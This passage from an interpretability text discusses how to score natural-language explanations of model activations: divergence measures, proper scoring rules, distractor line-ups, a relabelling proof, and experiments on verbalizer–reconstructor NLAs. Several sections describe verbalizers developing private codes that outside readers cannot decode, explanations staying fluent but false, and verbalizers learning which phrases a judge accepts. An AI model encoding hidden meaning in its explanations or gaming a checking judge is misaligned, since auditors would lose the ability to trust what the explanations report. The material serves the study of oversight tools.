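Even with a target posterior, researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between it and a reader's beliefs. If the target for "recipe" is 64%, an explanation that leaves the reader at 60% is clearly better than one that leaves the reader at 95%. Explanations that go wrong in different ways are harder to rank. For the three-bit model's activation (1, 1), "A is 1" leaves the reader too unsure about B, which it omits, while "A, B and C are all 1" leaves the reader too sure about C, which the activation doesn't store. Common measures of distance differ on which explanation is worse.

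### KL divergence in two directions

The KL divergence between the target posterior, T, and the reader's posterior, R, weights each input by its probability under the belief listed first, so KL(T ‖ R) and KL(R ‖ T) can differ.

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, so the score of 0.69 for "A is 1", calculated with natural logarithms, becomes 1 bit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes KL divergence as an observer's "mean excess surprise", which is how much more surprised the observer would be, on average, than someone with the right probabilities.

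With the target first, the distance measures the reader's extra surprise at the actual input. After "A is 1", the reader gives that input a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the distance is 1 bit. As before, the distance for "A, B and C are all 1" is infinite because that statement rules out 110. This order follows the usual convention, which Gibbs and Su (2002) set out in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*.

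If we put the reader's beliefs first, we draw inputs from them and measure how much those inputs would surprise someone who held the target posterior. This swaps the two scores. "A is 1" now scores infinity, because the reader still considers 100 and 101 possible and the activation rules them out. "A, B and C are all 1" now scores 1 bit.

The target-first divergence is infinite when a reader rules out something possible, and the reader-first divergence is infinite when a reader allows something impossible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the target-first version has no penalty for probability placed where the target has none. Such probability still raises the divergence indirectly, because probabilities add up to 1. Whatever the reader gives to 100 and 101 is missing from 110 and 111, which is why the divergence for "A is 1" is 1 bit.

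The target-first version that Andreas and colleagues chose is usually better for belief matching, because an auditor who has wrongly ruled out the truth may stop looking, while one who knows too little can continue. The reader-first version suits a tool that shows people a few example inputs, where every example should be possible but missing some kinds matters less.

Infinite scores are rare in practice, because a language model acting as reader hardly ever gives anything a probability of exactly zero. But the smallest probabilities it gives strongly affect the score. If the reader of "A, B and C are all 1" spreads 1% of its probability over the other seven inputs, the target-first divergence is 3.7 bits. If it spreads only 0.01% over them, the divergence is 7.0 bits. A few overconfident readings can therefore dominate an average.

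The direction also matters if researchers train a model to minimize the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, studied language models (students) that learn to imitate another model's next-token probabilities (the teacher's). They prove that when training with the teacher first has converged,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher ‖ student)

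where all three are averages and entropy measures uncertainty. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. The explanation "A is 1" happens to fit the same equation, since the reader has 2 bits of uncertainty, the target has 1 and the divergence is 1. Training with the student first usually made students more certain than their teachers, except in a toy model when the task was very hard.

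The choice of direction made little difference when the student could match the teacher closely. It also matters little when a reader's belief is close to the target. If the reader's belief is 60% and the target is 64%, both directions give 0.005 bits, but if the reader's belief is 95%, the result is 0.66 bits with the target first and 0.40 with the reader first. It seems likely that models trained to write explanations would become vaguer or more overconfident in the same way, but nobody has shown this.

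### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Other measures give the same result whichever belief comes first. Total variation, which appeared in the proof of the reward bound, is

TV(T, R) = ½ Σ |T(x) − R(x)|

It runs from 0 to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each belief with their average, M:

JS(T, R) = ½ KL(T ‖ M) + ½ KL(R ‖ M)

Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to draw an input from T or from R, and shows you only the input. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is how many bits you learn about the coin on average, so it can't exceed 1.

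| Explanation | KL, target first | KL, reader first | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is 1 and B is 1" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A is 1" | 1 bit | infinite | 1/2 | 0.311 bits |
| "A, B and C are all 1" | infinite | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.311 bits |
| "A is 0 and B is 0" | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 bit |

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon give the vague explanation and the overconfident one the same distance from the target. "A is 1" spreads the reader's belief over twice as many inputs as the target does, and "A, B and C are all 1" spreads it over half as many. Both measures are symmetric, so they stay the same when the reader's belief and the target are swapped, even though the swap turns vagueness into overconfidence.

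Total variation also does not reflect how an error is distributed. In an example adapted from Gibbs and Su, ten inputs are equally probable given the activation, and two readers have each wrongly ruled out five of them. The first reader divides the probability evenly among the remaining five, while the second gives 60% to one and 10% to each of the other four. Both are at a total variation of 1/2 from the target, but the reader-first KL divergence is 1 bit for the first reader and 1.55 bits for the second.

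Total variation is still a good choice when the reader will use the belief to make a decision, because it limits how much reward they can lose through the error. Jensen–Shannon suits comparisons in which neither belief is the standard, such as comparing the beliefs of two people who have read the same explanation.

### When some errors are near misses

"A is 1 and B is 0" describes (1, 1) better than "A is 0 and B is 0" does, because it gets one of the two stored bits right. But it would get the worst possible value in all four columns of the table, because the activation rules out every input that description allows.

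The Wasserstein distance gives partial credit. It treats the reader's probability as material to be moved until it matches the target, and finds the cheapest way to move it:

W(T, R) = the lowest achievable average of d(x, y), where x follows T and y follows R

Here d(x, y) is the distance between inputs x and y. A natural choice for the three-bit model is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ. After "A is 1 and B is 0", all the probability has to move by one bit, from 100 to 110 and from 101 to 111, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. After "A is 0 and B is 0", all the probability has to move by two bits, so the distance is 2. "A is 1" and "A, B and C are all 1" both give a distance of 1/2, because half the probability has to move by one bit.

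*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that the Wasserstein distance equals total variation if any two different inputs count as one unit apart. Everything the Wasserstein distance adds to total variation therefore comes from the choice of d, the distance between inputs.

Choosing a distance is easy for counts, dates and positions on a map. For the transformer that counts letters, a reader who believes the count is 4 when it is 3 should do better than one who believes it is 8. Choosing one is much harder for text. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ only in the order of the names, but that changes who lent the book.

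Researchers can also build near misses into the beliefs and keep KL divergence. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026), a study of grammar, represents each meaning by probabilities that fall as the number of differing features grows:

m_t(u) ∝ exp(−d(u, t))

Here t is the intended meaning and u is any meaning. If we soften both the target and the reader's beliefs like this in the three-bit model, the target-first KL divergence is 0.67 bits for "A is 1 and B is 0" and 1.33 bits for "A is 0 and B is 0". But the softening also gives vague and overconfident interpretations nearly the same score. The vague "A is 1" scores 0.16 bits, and the overconfident "A, B and C are all 1" scores 0.17.

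### Scoring a reader without knowing the target

All the distances so far require the target posterior. Weather forecasters have a similar problem because nobody knows the true probability of rain tomorrow, but they can score a forecast by whether it rains. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed this approach in the 1970s for meteorology, economics and psychology.

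*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the general theory of scoring rules, which assign a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their true beliefs.

Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose a text has a 64% chance of being a recipe, and the score is the probability the reader gave to the right answer. A reader who says 64% expects a score of 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54, while a reader who claims to be certain it is a recipe expects 0.64. Researchers who average the probability on the right answer therefore favour explanations that make readers too sure. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which answer the reader thinks most probable.

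Two rules that are strictly proper are

log loss = −log R(x*)

Brier loss = Σ (R(x) − 1[x = x*])²

where x* is the actual input and 1[x = x*] is 1 for that input and 0 for the others. The expected log loss exceeds its lowest possible value by KL(T ‖ R), the target-first divergence. The expected Brier loss exceeds its lowest value by the squared distance, Σ (T(x) − R(x))². As with probes, the lowest value is the same for every explanation method tested on the same activations. Researchers can therefore find out which method leaves readers closer to the target by asking for their probabilities and looking up the answers.

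The Brier loss shows this in the three-bit model. When the activation is (1, 1), the input is 110 half the time and 111 the other half:

| Explanation | Loss if the input is 110 | Loss if the input is 111 | Average loss | Squared distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is 1 and B is 1" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "A is 1" | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| "A, B and C are all 1" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
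| "A is 0 and B is 0" | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |

The average loss is always the squared distance plus 1/2. The loss on a single input can mislead, since "A, B and C are all 1" has no loss when the input happens to be 111, but the average corrects for this.

Squared distance is symmetric, but it still separates the vague explanation from the overconfident one because squaring makes large errors count for more. "A is 1" is wrong by 1/4 on each of four inputs, while "A, B and C are all 1" is wrong by 1/2 on each of two. Squaring can also produce odd rankings. If the activation stored only A, the target for A = 1 would cover four inputs. "A, B and C are all 1" would then have a squared distance of 3/4 and "A is 0" only 1/2, even though "A is 0" rules out all four. This can't happen with only two possible answers, so the Brier loss suits yes-or-no questions. The Brier loss is also bounded, so one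 confident mistake can't dominate the average. Log loss is better for long lists of candidates and wherever confident mistakes are dangerous.

This shortcut has two conditions. The first is that the writer sees only the activation. A writer who could also see the input would report C correctly every time and have a loss of 0, which is lower than the loss of the best possible explanation of the activation.

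The other problem is that the target is the exact posterior, so for a language model, a copy of the text would usually score best. Researchers could instead score readers against a coarser target by drawing the "right answer" at random from inputs with nearly the same activation. In the version of the three-bit model with a faint trace of C, they would count 111 as the right answer half the time when the input was 110.

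Gneiting and Raftery also describe proper rules that give credit for near misses. The energy score, written as a loss, is

average of d(X, x*) − ½ × average of d(X, X′)

where X and X′ are independent draws from the reader's beliefs. The average distance between the reader's guesses and the truth would not be a proper score by itself, because readers could do best by putting all their belief on one central guess. Subtracting half the spread of the guesses corrects this. With the Hamming distance, the expected loss for "A is 0 and B is 0" is 2 above the minimum, compared with 1 for "A is 1 and B is 0". So researchers can give partial credit without calculating a Wasserstein distance or a target.

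### Easy and hard distractors

No reader can give a probability to every possible text, so researchers offer a short list containing the actual input and some distractors, as Andreas and colleagues did. The scores then depend heavily on the distractors.

Suppose the input is 110 and the reader, a literal listener, has to choose between it and one distractor. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the reader guesses. This is how often the reader is right:

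| Explanation | Random distractor | Differs only in A | Differs only in B | Differs only in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is 1" | 79% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| "A is 1 and B is 1" | 93% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

"A is 1" looks quite good with random distractors, because most of them have a different A or are easy to guess. The distractor that differs only in B reveals that B is missing, because "A is 1" doesn't help a reader rule it out. Readers of NLA explanations had the same trouble when Denamganaï replaced accounts of other conversations with nearly correct accounts of the same conversation.

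The distractor that differs only in C is a control. The activation can't distinguish it from the input, so no faithful explanation should get a reader above 50% on average. If readers do better, the writer has probably seen the input, or something else about the candidates reveals which one is the input.

An infinite divergence can also go undetected when the list is short. Suppose the input is 111 and the explanation is "A, B and C are all 1". The reader wrongly rules out 110, which affects the score only if 110 is on the list. With three distractors drawn at random from the other seven inputs, 110 is missing 57% of the time, and the explanation then gets a perfect score.

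The number of candidates also limits what a test can measure. Choosing among ten equally probable ones takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so a ten-way test can't distinguish an explanation that conveys 5 bits from one that conveys 50. Lek and colleagues' judge picked the true continuation from ten candidates almost every time, which left little room to detect a better explanation.

How the answers left off the list are handled may also affect the result. Zucchet and Linderman compared student and teacher on only the most probable tokens. The student's uncertainty depended on whether they rescaled those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 or put all the other tokens into a single extra category. For a reader, the extra category would be an option such as "none of these", which lets the reader report that the explanation fits none of the candidates.

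### Valuing an explanation by what the reader gains

A reader may need only some of what an activation contains. Harding and colleagues measure the goodness of an explanation by how much it helps the listener to act:

goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch causes fires, drought causes fires, it takes both, or either is enough. In fact it takes both. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out only the possibility that drought alone is responsible, and "Because there was a drought" rules out only thatch alone. Each answer raises the probability he gives the truth from 1/4 to 1/3, so they score equally on a measure of information. But Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof,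 and only the answer about thatch bears directly on that decision.

The example depends on Bob being an imperfect decision-maker. His reward is 0 if he replaces the roof. If he keeps it, his reward is −1 when thatch contributes to fires and 1 when it doesn't. Three of the four possibilities involve thatch, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof without hearing either answer, and both would have a goodness of 0. Harding and colleagues allow for mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to

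exp(β × expected reward)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, and Bob as a literal listener, the answer about thatch has a goodness of 0.11 and the answer about drought has −0.04. The true and informative answer about drought leaves him slightly worse off than silence would, because it makes keeping the roof look safer than before.

In the three-bit model, if the reader gets a reward of 1 for predicting the output, goodness is the same as simulatability, and a false claim about C does not reduce the reader's reward. Now suppose the reader can choose whether to bet on C, winning 1 if right and losing 3 if wrong. Readers of "A is 1" or "A is 1 and B is 1" decline. A reader of "A, B and C are all 1" accepts and loses 1 on average.

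A measure based on reward is therefore only as broad as the decisions it includes. Harding and colleagues allow for a weighted mix of decisions when the speaker doesn't know which one the listener faces. They also propose a general-purpose task in which the listener picks what to change in order to alter the outcome. In the three-bit model, that would mean picking A. None of the explanations above would help, because they include what the bits are but not which one matters.

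Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem that, under mild conditions, any proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question amounts to a weighted mix of simple decisions. In each decision, acting is worthwhile only if the probability of "yes" exceeds some threshold q. The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights them in proportion to 1 / (q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This makes log loss a reasonable choice for someone who would act on even a small chance that a model is deceiving its users.

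Expected reward is a suitable measure when the reader's decision is known in advance, but distance from the target is safer when later uses are uncertain. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a passenger who can use only two words to tell an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. The best two words for keeping the car straight mean "straight" and "veering". Words that each cover half the circle convey the angle most accurately. They are worse for driving straight but could help with other tasks, such as turning left or right. In the paper's experiments with neural networks that named objects in photographs, rewarding accurate communication as well as success at the task helped the networks communicate about kinds of image they hadn't seen in training.

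### Charging for length

None of the measures described so far limits the length of an explanation. Harding and colleagues subtract a penalty from the speaker's expected reward, and this penalty can cover a message's length, obscurity and complexity.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, charge for information instead. They study how languages divide up colours. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and the listener forms a belief about the colour. In the notation of belief matching, an efficient language minimizes

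bits the word conveys about the speaker's belief + β × average KL(T ‖ R)

where T is the speaker's belief, R is the listener's, and β is now the price of inaccuracy. If β is 1 or less, the best language uses one word for everything. As β rises, the best language uses more and more words.

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared these ideal languages with data from American English and 110 languages of non-industrialized societies, whose speakers had named 330 colour samples. All the real languages were close to the best accuracy possible for the amount of information they conveyed. On languages held out for testing, the average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 when the researchers penalized the number of common colour words instead of the number of bits. This is good evidence about how people name colours, but it doesn't follow that explanations of activations should use the same trade-off.

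The trade-off works well for colours because they blend into each other. Zaslavsky and colleagues represent each colour by a bell-shaped spread of probability, so similar colours overlap and one word can cover several of them at little cost. The three-bit model has no such overlap. Reporting A conveys 1 bit and lowers the average divergence by 1 bit, and reporting B does exactly the same. If β is above 1, the best explanation reports both bits, and if β is below 1, it reports neither. No price favours reporting A alone, even though only A affects the output. To get that result, the formula needs a term for reward, and Tucker and colleagues combine all three:

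λ_U × expected reward − λ_I × average KL(T ‖ R) − λ_C × bits conveyed

They maximize this total, and the λs set how much each term counts.

A penalty in bits suits the study of whole languages, but it misses much of what makes an explanation tiring to read. An explanation that repeats the same fact five times conveys no more information than one that mentions it once, so it gets no larger penalty. For human readers, a penalty per word better reflects the effort of reading. How large it should be depends on how many explanations they have to read. Someone skimming explanations of every token in a long transcript might want five words for each, while someone investigating a single suspicious activation might gladly read five paragraphs.

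## Who the reader is, and whether words mean what they say

Every belief score compares the target posterior with the beliefs of a particular reader, so the score can change with the reader. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing an essay in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate after reading NLA explanations of a few activations from the text than after reading the text itself.

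A perfect reasoner with the text would hardly need the explanations. But Qwen can't reliably draw these conclusions when asked, and the explanations spare it some of the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an explanation that teaches Qwen a lot could teach Opus almost nothing.

Readers also differ in what they take words to mean. There are four main candidates for the role:

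- The co-trained reconstructor learned to read from the verbalizer's own explanations, so it knows any conventions the two share. It produces a vector rather than a belief about the input. To make it a reader, Denamganaï has it turn both the explanation and a statement about the input into vectors, and counts the statement as more believable the closer the two are.
- An independent language model brings ordinary English and a great deal of general knowledge. It can guess details that the explanation never conveyed, so researchers need to find out how well it does without the explanation.
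- A simulated human brings only the habits in the data behind it. The one that Andreas and colleagues used agreed with people 77% to 83% of the time, but it had to interpret only short phrases about colours, birds and cars.
- A person brings ordinary English, some expertise and some expectations about the tool. Šekrst and Geld worry about the expectations. Some news reports presented NLAs as revealing a model's real thoughts, and a regulator who believes this may treat an explanation as testimony, or treat the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

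### Relabelling every explanation

In the three-bit model, the explanation "A is 0 and B is 0" contains the right information in a code that swaps the digits. Denamganaï generalizes this example and proves that reconstruction scores can't guarantee that an outside reader will understand an explanation.

The NLA's two halves are the verbalizer, V, and the reconstructor, R. A relabelling, σ, replaces every possible text with a text and never gives two different texts the same replacement, so it can always be undone. We can use σ to change both halves. The new verbalizer writes σ(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and the new reconstructor undoes the relabelling and then does what the old one did. In symbols, V becomes σ ∘ V and R becomes R ∘ σ⁻¹, where the operation on the right happens first.

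The first proposition is that no reconstruction score changes. The proof is one line:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The relabelling and its reversal cancel, so every activation gets the same reconstruction as before. FVE, cosine similarity and any other score that depends only on the original and reconstructed activations therefore stay the same.

The other proposition is about an outside reader, M. Let J(M, V) be how well M can tell true statements from false ones using V's explanations. Let M ∘ σ be a reader who applies σ to each text and then interprets the result as M would. Then

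J(M, σ ∘ V) = J(M ∘ σ, V)

On the left, M reads σ(z). On the right, the other reader receives z, turns it into σ(z) and interprets that as M would. Both reach the same conclusions, so they get the same score. Relabelling the explanations is therefore equivalent to shuffling the meanings the reader assigns to them. The score stays the same under every relabelling only if it doesn't depend on what the reader takes the words to mean.

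Suppose the three-bit model's verbalizer always reports A and B correctly. It needs four sentences, one for each pair of values, and there are 24 ways to relabel them. All 24 allow perfect reconstruction. One of them swaps 0 and 1, which makes a literal listener rule out the actual input every time. Only the relabelling that leaves every sentence unchanged gives the literal listener the right belief about all four activations. Nine give a false sentence for every activation. On average, a random relabelling gives a true sentence for one activation in four, which is no better than picking sentences at random.

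The argument also applies to belief matching if the reader trains together with the writer, because the reader could learn to undo the relabelling and the belief score would stay the same too. Belief matching avoids the problem only if the reader's understanding of words is fixed in advance.

The propositions compare different versions of one NLA. As Denamganaï points out, reconstruction and readability could still be correlated among the NLAs that training produces. Most relabellings are bizarre, such as one that replaces descriptions of recipes with descriptions of tax law, and training has no obvious way to produce them. The warm start and the KL penalty also keep the text in fluent English, as Šekrst and Geld note. But a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, so neither guarantees that the words have their usual meanings.

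### Do better reconstructions come with better explanations?

Bazzani and Mossing trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B, using four versions of the method, and tested them on tasks similar to those an auditor might face. In the first 100 iterations, reconstruction improved and scores rose sharply on every task. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model had solved a maths problem. The researchers suggest that details useful to an auditor may be replaced by details more useful for reconstruction.

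An experiment that Denamganaï cites separates the two more sharply. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the texts used for the warm start. One set contained Claude's usual summaries, and the other contained statements that Claude was told to make related to the text but false. By the end of training, the NLA that started from the usual summaries had an FVE of 0.70, and the one that started from false statements had 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

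Reinforcement learning did little to correct the false start, raising the share of plausible claims from 0.08% to 0.7%. With the usual start, it lowered that share from 21% to 7.6%.

The experiment shows that similar reconstruction scores can come with a tenfold difference in plausible claims, though it doesn't illustrate the propositions exactly, because the two NLAs aren't relabellings of each other. There are at least two possible reasons for the similar scores. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and those last few words may be enough for much of the reconstruction. The false claims may also be wrong in a consistent way that the reconstructor learns to decode, which would be a private convention. The experiment doesn't settle which reason matters more, and it used one small, fairly old model and a reduced set of training documents.

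The same researchers tried adding a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start summary. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 iterations, presumably because it was the same for every activation and took up space that the verbalizer could use for something informative. So training can remove useless words, but there is no similar reason to expect it to remove false words that help the reconstructor.

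### Line-ups of true and false accounts

In Denamganaï's test, mentioned earlier, readers rank a true account of a conversation against other accounts. The line-ups work as follows:

1. The NLA explains one activation from near the end of a real conversation.
2. Qwen2.5-7B reads the conversation and writes a short account of one aspect of it: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did or what the assistant did.
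3. Qwen edits this account into as many as eight rivals, each with one or two claims changed. For instance, an account of a user writing a "reality-shifting adventure" gets a rival about a time-travelling one.
4. Filters remove rivals that aren't fluent or whose new words occur in the conversation. They also remove any rival that a judge with the conversation prefers to the true account. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because it tends to favour whichever account comes first.
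5. A reader with only the explanation ranks the accounts. Its score is the share of rivals that it places below the true account, with ties counting as half.

A reader who guesses should score 0.5, but editing can leave traces. If the rivals sound slightly less natural, a reader could find the original without any evidence. So Denamganaï also gives each reader the explanation of a different conversation and calls the resulting score the shuffled-evidence floor. The final measure is

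gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

One reader, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had to name a single account each time. It scored 0.615 with the right explanations of Qwen's activations and 0.563 with the wrong ones, so its gain was 12%. If every line-up had contained all eight rivals, those scores would mean it named the true account about 32% of the time with the right explanation and 22% with the wrong one.

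The table gives the gains for 96 conversations with Qwen. In the easier version, the alternatives are true accounts of other conversations. In the last column, the true account is reworded but the alternatives are not, so a reader can't succeed just by recognizing the original wording. Gains in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Reader | What it reads | Other conversations | Edited rivals | Edited rivals, true account reworded |
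|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Conversation | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Language model | Explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Small entailment model | Conversation | 56% | 63% | not tested |
| Small entailment model | Explanation | (3%) | (7%) | (3%) |
| Qwen's reconstructor | Explanation | 58% | 18% | (2%) |
| Gemma's reconstructor | Explanation | 64% | 18% | (7%) |
| Qwen's reconstructor | Activation | 60% | 18% | (2%) |
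| Linear probe | Activation | 74% | 17% | (5%) |

Most readers could identify the conversation but could barely tell a true account of it from a false one. With Gemma's explanations, the language model's gain against edited rivals was 26%, and 25% after rewording.

How useful the explanations appear depends on the reader. The small entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, could use the conversation, but the explanations barely helped it, even when it only had to identify the conversation. Someone who tested only that reader would conclude that the explanations were useless. Testing only the reconstructors, with the original wording, would lead to too optimistic a conclusion, because their gains against edited rivals mostly disappeared after rewording. The language model's gain remained after rewording, but the experiment was too small to establish that it was larger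 than the others.

These results don't show how much of the detail was missing from the activation. The probe tried to predict a numerical summary of the conversation, and its gain after rewording was only 5%. Using the correct summary instead of the probe's prediction would have given a gain of 60%, so the summary could distinguish many of the accounts, but the probe couldn't recover enough of it. The activation may have lost the details or stored them in a form that this probe can't read.

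A gain of 12% is therefore a poor result for an auditor who wants details, but it doesn't prove that the explanations misrepresent the activation. To prove that, we would need to know how confident the readers were as well as how they ranked the accounts.

The filters also partly explain the near-perfect results from the conversation, because they used a judge that had read it. But the entailment model still scored 63%, so the differences between the accounts were usually plain enough for a much simpler reader to find.

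### Other ways to put an activation into words

The weak results aren't limited to NLAs. Denamganaï also gave the same language model text from two other tools in place of the NLA explanations. One tool, the logit lens, treats the activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens the model being studied would then be most likely to output. The other was an activation oracle.

| Source of the text | Other conversations | Edited rivals |
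|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NLA | 73% | 12% |
| Qwen, logit lens | 6% | (2%) |
| Gemma, NLA | 77% | 26% |
| Gemma, activation oracle | 60% | 19% |
| Gemma, logit lens | 21% | 7% |

The oracle's results are for the same activation that the NLA explained. At the oracle's usual layer, its gain against edited rivals was only 8%. The comparison is a little unfair to the oracle, because its only instruction was "Describe this text." Its purpose is to answer specific questions, so it might do better with questions about the claims on which the accounts differ. The logit lens might also do better if another model first summarized its list of tokens.

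The oracle and the NLA gave quite different descriptions of the same activation. When a language model split their texts into short concepts, 71% of the oracle's concepts had no support in the NLA's explanation, and 84% of the NLA's concepts had none in the oracle's much shorter answer. In the examples Denamganaï inspected, the oracle's answers were about the content of the conversation, while the NLA's explanations were about the format and plan of the reply. Both descriptions could be true, but they would leave a reader with different beliefs about the input.

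### Looking for private conventions

Outside readers may do badly because the verbalizer reports the details in a private code. Codes like the false "mirror" in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* involve more than sentence structure, because an independent reconstructor that had learned from differently phrased sentences couldn't use most of them either. In the marketplace scenario, one code used a detail that the model hadn't read yet. The verbalizer couldn't have known that detail, so it could use the words to encode something else.

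A similar pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, which was trained on real text. Only 6% of the words that the verbalizer listed as appearing in the text were actually there, but the reconstruction depended on 48% of the listed words.

Denamganaï tested the larger NLAs for codes by swapping reconstructors. If Qwen's verbalizer and reconstructor share a code, Qwen's reconstructor should gain more from the explanations than Gemma's, which never trained with that verbalizer. But against edited rivals, the two gained almost equally with the original wording, and Gemma's gained slightly but not significantly more after rewording. When they only had to identify the conversation, Gemma's reconstructor did better, and the difference was clear after rewording.

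The reverse swap gave mixed results. With the original wording, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did, which suggests the Gemma pair shares some conventions. After rewording, it gained 18 points less, because its score fell below the shuffled-evidence floor. Denamganaï has no explanation for this reversal. Private conventions can't be the main reason for the poor results on edited rivals, because even the reconstructors that would share those conventions did badly.

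Both NLAs come from the same training method, so their reconstructors might have learned some of the same unusual uses of words. Swapping one reconstructor for the other wouldn't reveal these shared uses, and a reader of ordinary English would miss them.

Rewording is a weaker test because it can leave a code intact, as translating "mirror" into French can. When another model paraphrased Qwen's explanations, the typical reconstruction moved only 2% as far as it would have with an explanation of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15% as far. But about 5% of the paraphrases moved it more than 25% as far, even though a judge had found that they kept the meaning. Denamganaï found nothing in the text that would let a person recognize these cases.

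### Training with an outside reader

A more direct way to keep words tied to their ordinary meanings is to include an independent reader in the training. Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs for 50 more iterations while a language model checked the claims in each explanation. True claims increased the verbalizer's reward and false ones reduced it. The share of true claims rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the explanations became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

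When the same reward was applied throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, probably because vague claims are less likely to be false. In the three-bit model, this kind of judge would not penalize "A is 1" for omitting B, and it would reward a lucky guess about C. A reward based on the reader's posterior would penalize both omissions and guesses, as long as the reader's target comes from the activation and not from the full text.

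Even an independent judge might not stay independent. If its weights never change, it can't learn a new code, but the verbalizer can still learn which phrases the judge tends to accept, so a different reader should do the final test.

### The case for testing with people

A language model stood in for human readers in the line-up experiment, because Denamganaï couldn't run it with people at that scale. Some checks support this substitution. When Denamganaï added an invented word to both the explanation and the true account, the model nearly always picked the true account, so it was using the evidence. Model readers also showed no sign of preferring accounts written by their own kind of model. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the accounts, but its gain as the reader was 11%, slightly below DeepSeek's 12%.

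Those checks don't establish that a person would reach the same beliefs. Someone who trusts an explanation might accept an invented name that a language model would ignore. An experienced reader might do better than the language model by learning which parts to distrust. The same text could therefore score differently with a regulator than with an interpretability researcher, and the average of the two scores might not be accurate for either reader.

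People aren't always the right readers to test, however. In the auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents read the explanations, so the best test for that use is to give the explanations to the same model with the same instructions. Human testing matters most when a person will decide what to do based on an explanation, especially if they can't check it against the input.

A reasonable compromise is to give people a sample of the line-ups and compare their answers with the language model's. Participants should state how probable they find each account, not how convincing they find the explanation, because ratings of plausibility were a poor guide in the study by Chen and colleagues. Some participants should get explanations of the wrong conversation, to measure how much they can guess from the accounts alone.

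Measuring small gains would require a fairly large sample. Even with 96 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the language model's gain of 12% ran from about 5% to 19%. But a small study could detect a large disagreement, for example if people couldn't identify conversations that the language model identifies easily. In that case, the language model's scores would be a poor guide to what people learn from the explanations.

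## Beliefs about the input and beliefs about the model's processing

Suppose a reader understands an explanation exactly as the writer meant it and reaches the target posterior. The reader then knows everything the activation reveals about the input, but an auditor can usually read the input directly. The deepest disagreement between belief matching and rival approaches is over whether the reader has learned anything about the model.

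We can apply all five tests to the same four explanations in the three-bit model. As before, the input is 110, the activation is (1, 1), and the model outputs A.

| Test | "A is 1 and B is 1" | "A is 1" | "A, B and C are all 1" | "A is 0 and B is 0" (in code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching: distance from the target | 0 | 1 bit | infinite | infinite |
| Reconstruction: squared error | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
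| Behaviour prediction: correct predictions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Probing: claims that probes confirm | both | the only one | A and B, not C | neither |
| Causal intervention: bits that affect the output | A, not B | A | A, not B or C | A, but with the wrong value |

Belief matching picks "A is 1 and B is 1", the only explanation that reports everything the activation stores and nothing else. Reconstruction can't distinguish it from the explanation that adds a guess about C or the one written in code, because the reconstructor can ignore the guess and decipher the code.

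In the prediction row, the reader knows that the model outputs A but doesn't know the value of A. All explanations that give the right value are then equally good.

Probes support the claims that A and B are 1 and reject the claim about C. Interventions support only the claim about A. By that test, "A is 1" is the best of the four explanations because the output depends on everything it describes. Interventions also count against the coded explanation, according to which A is 0. If A were already 0, setting it to 0 would change nothing, but the output changes.

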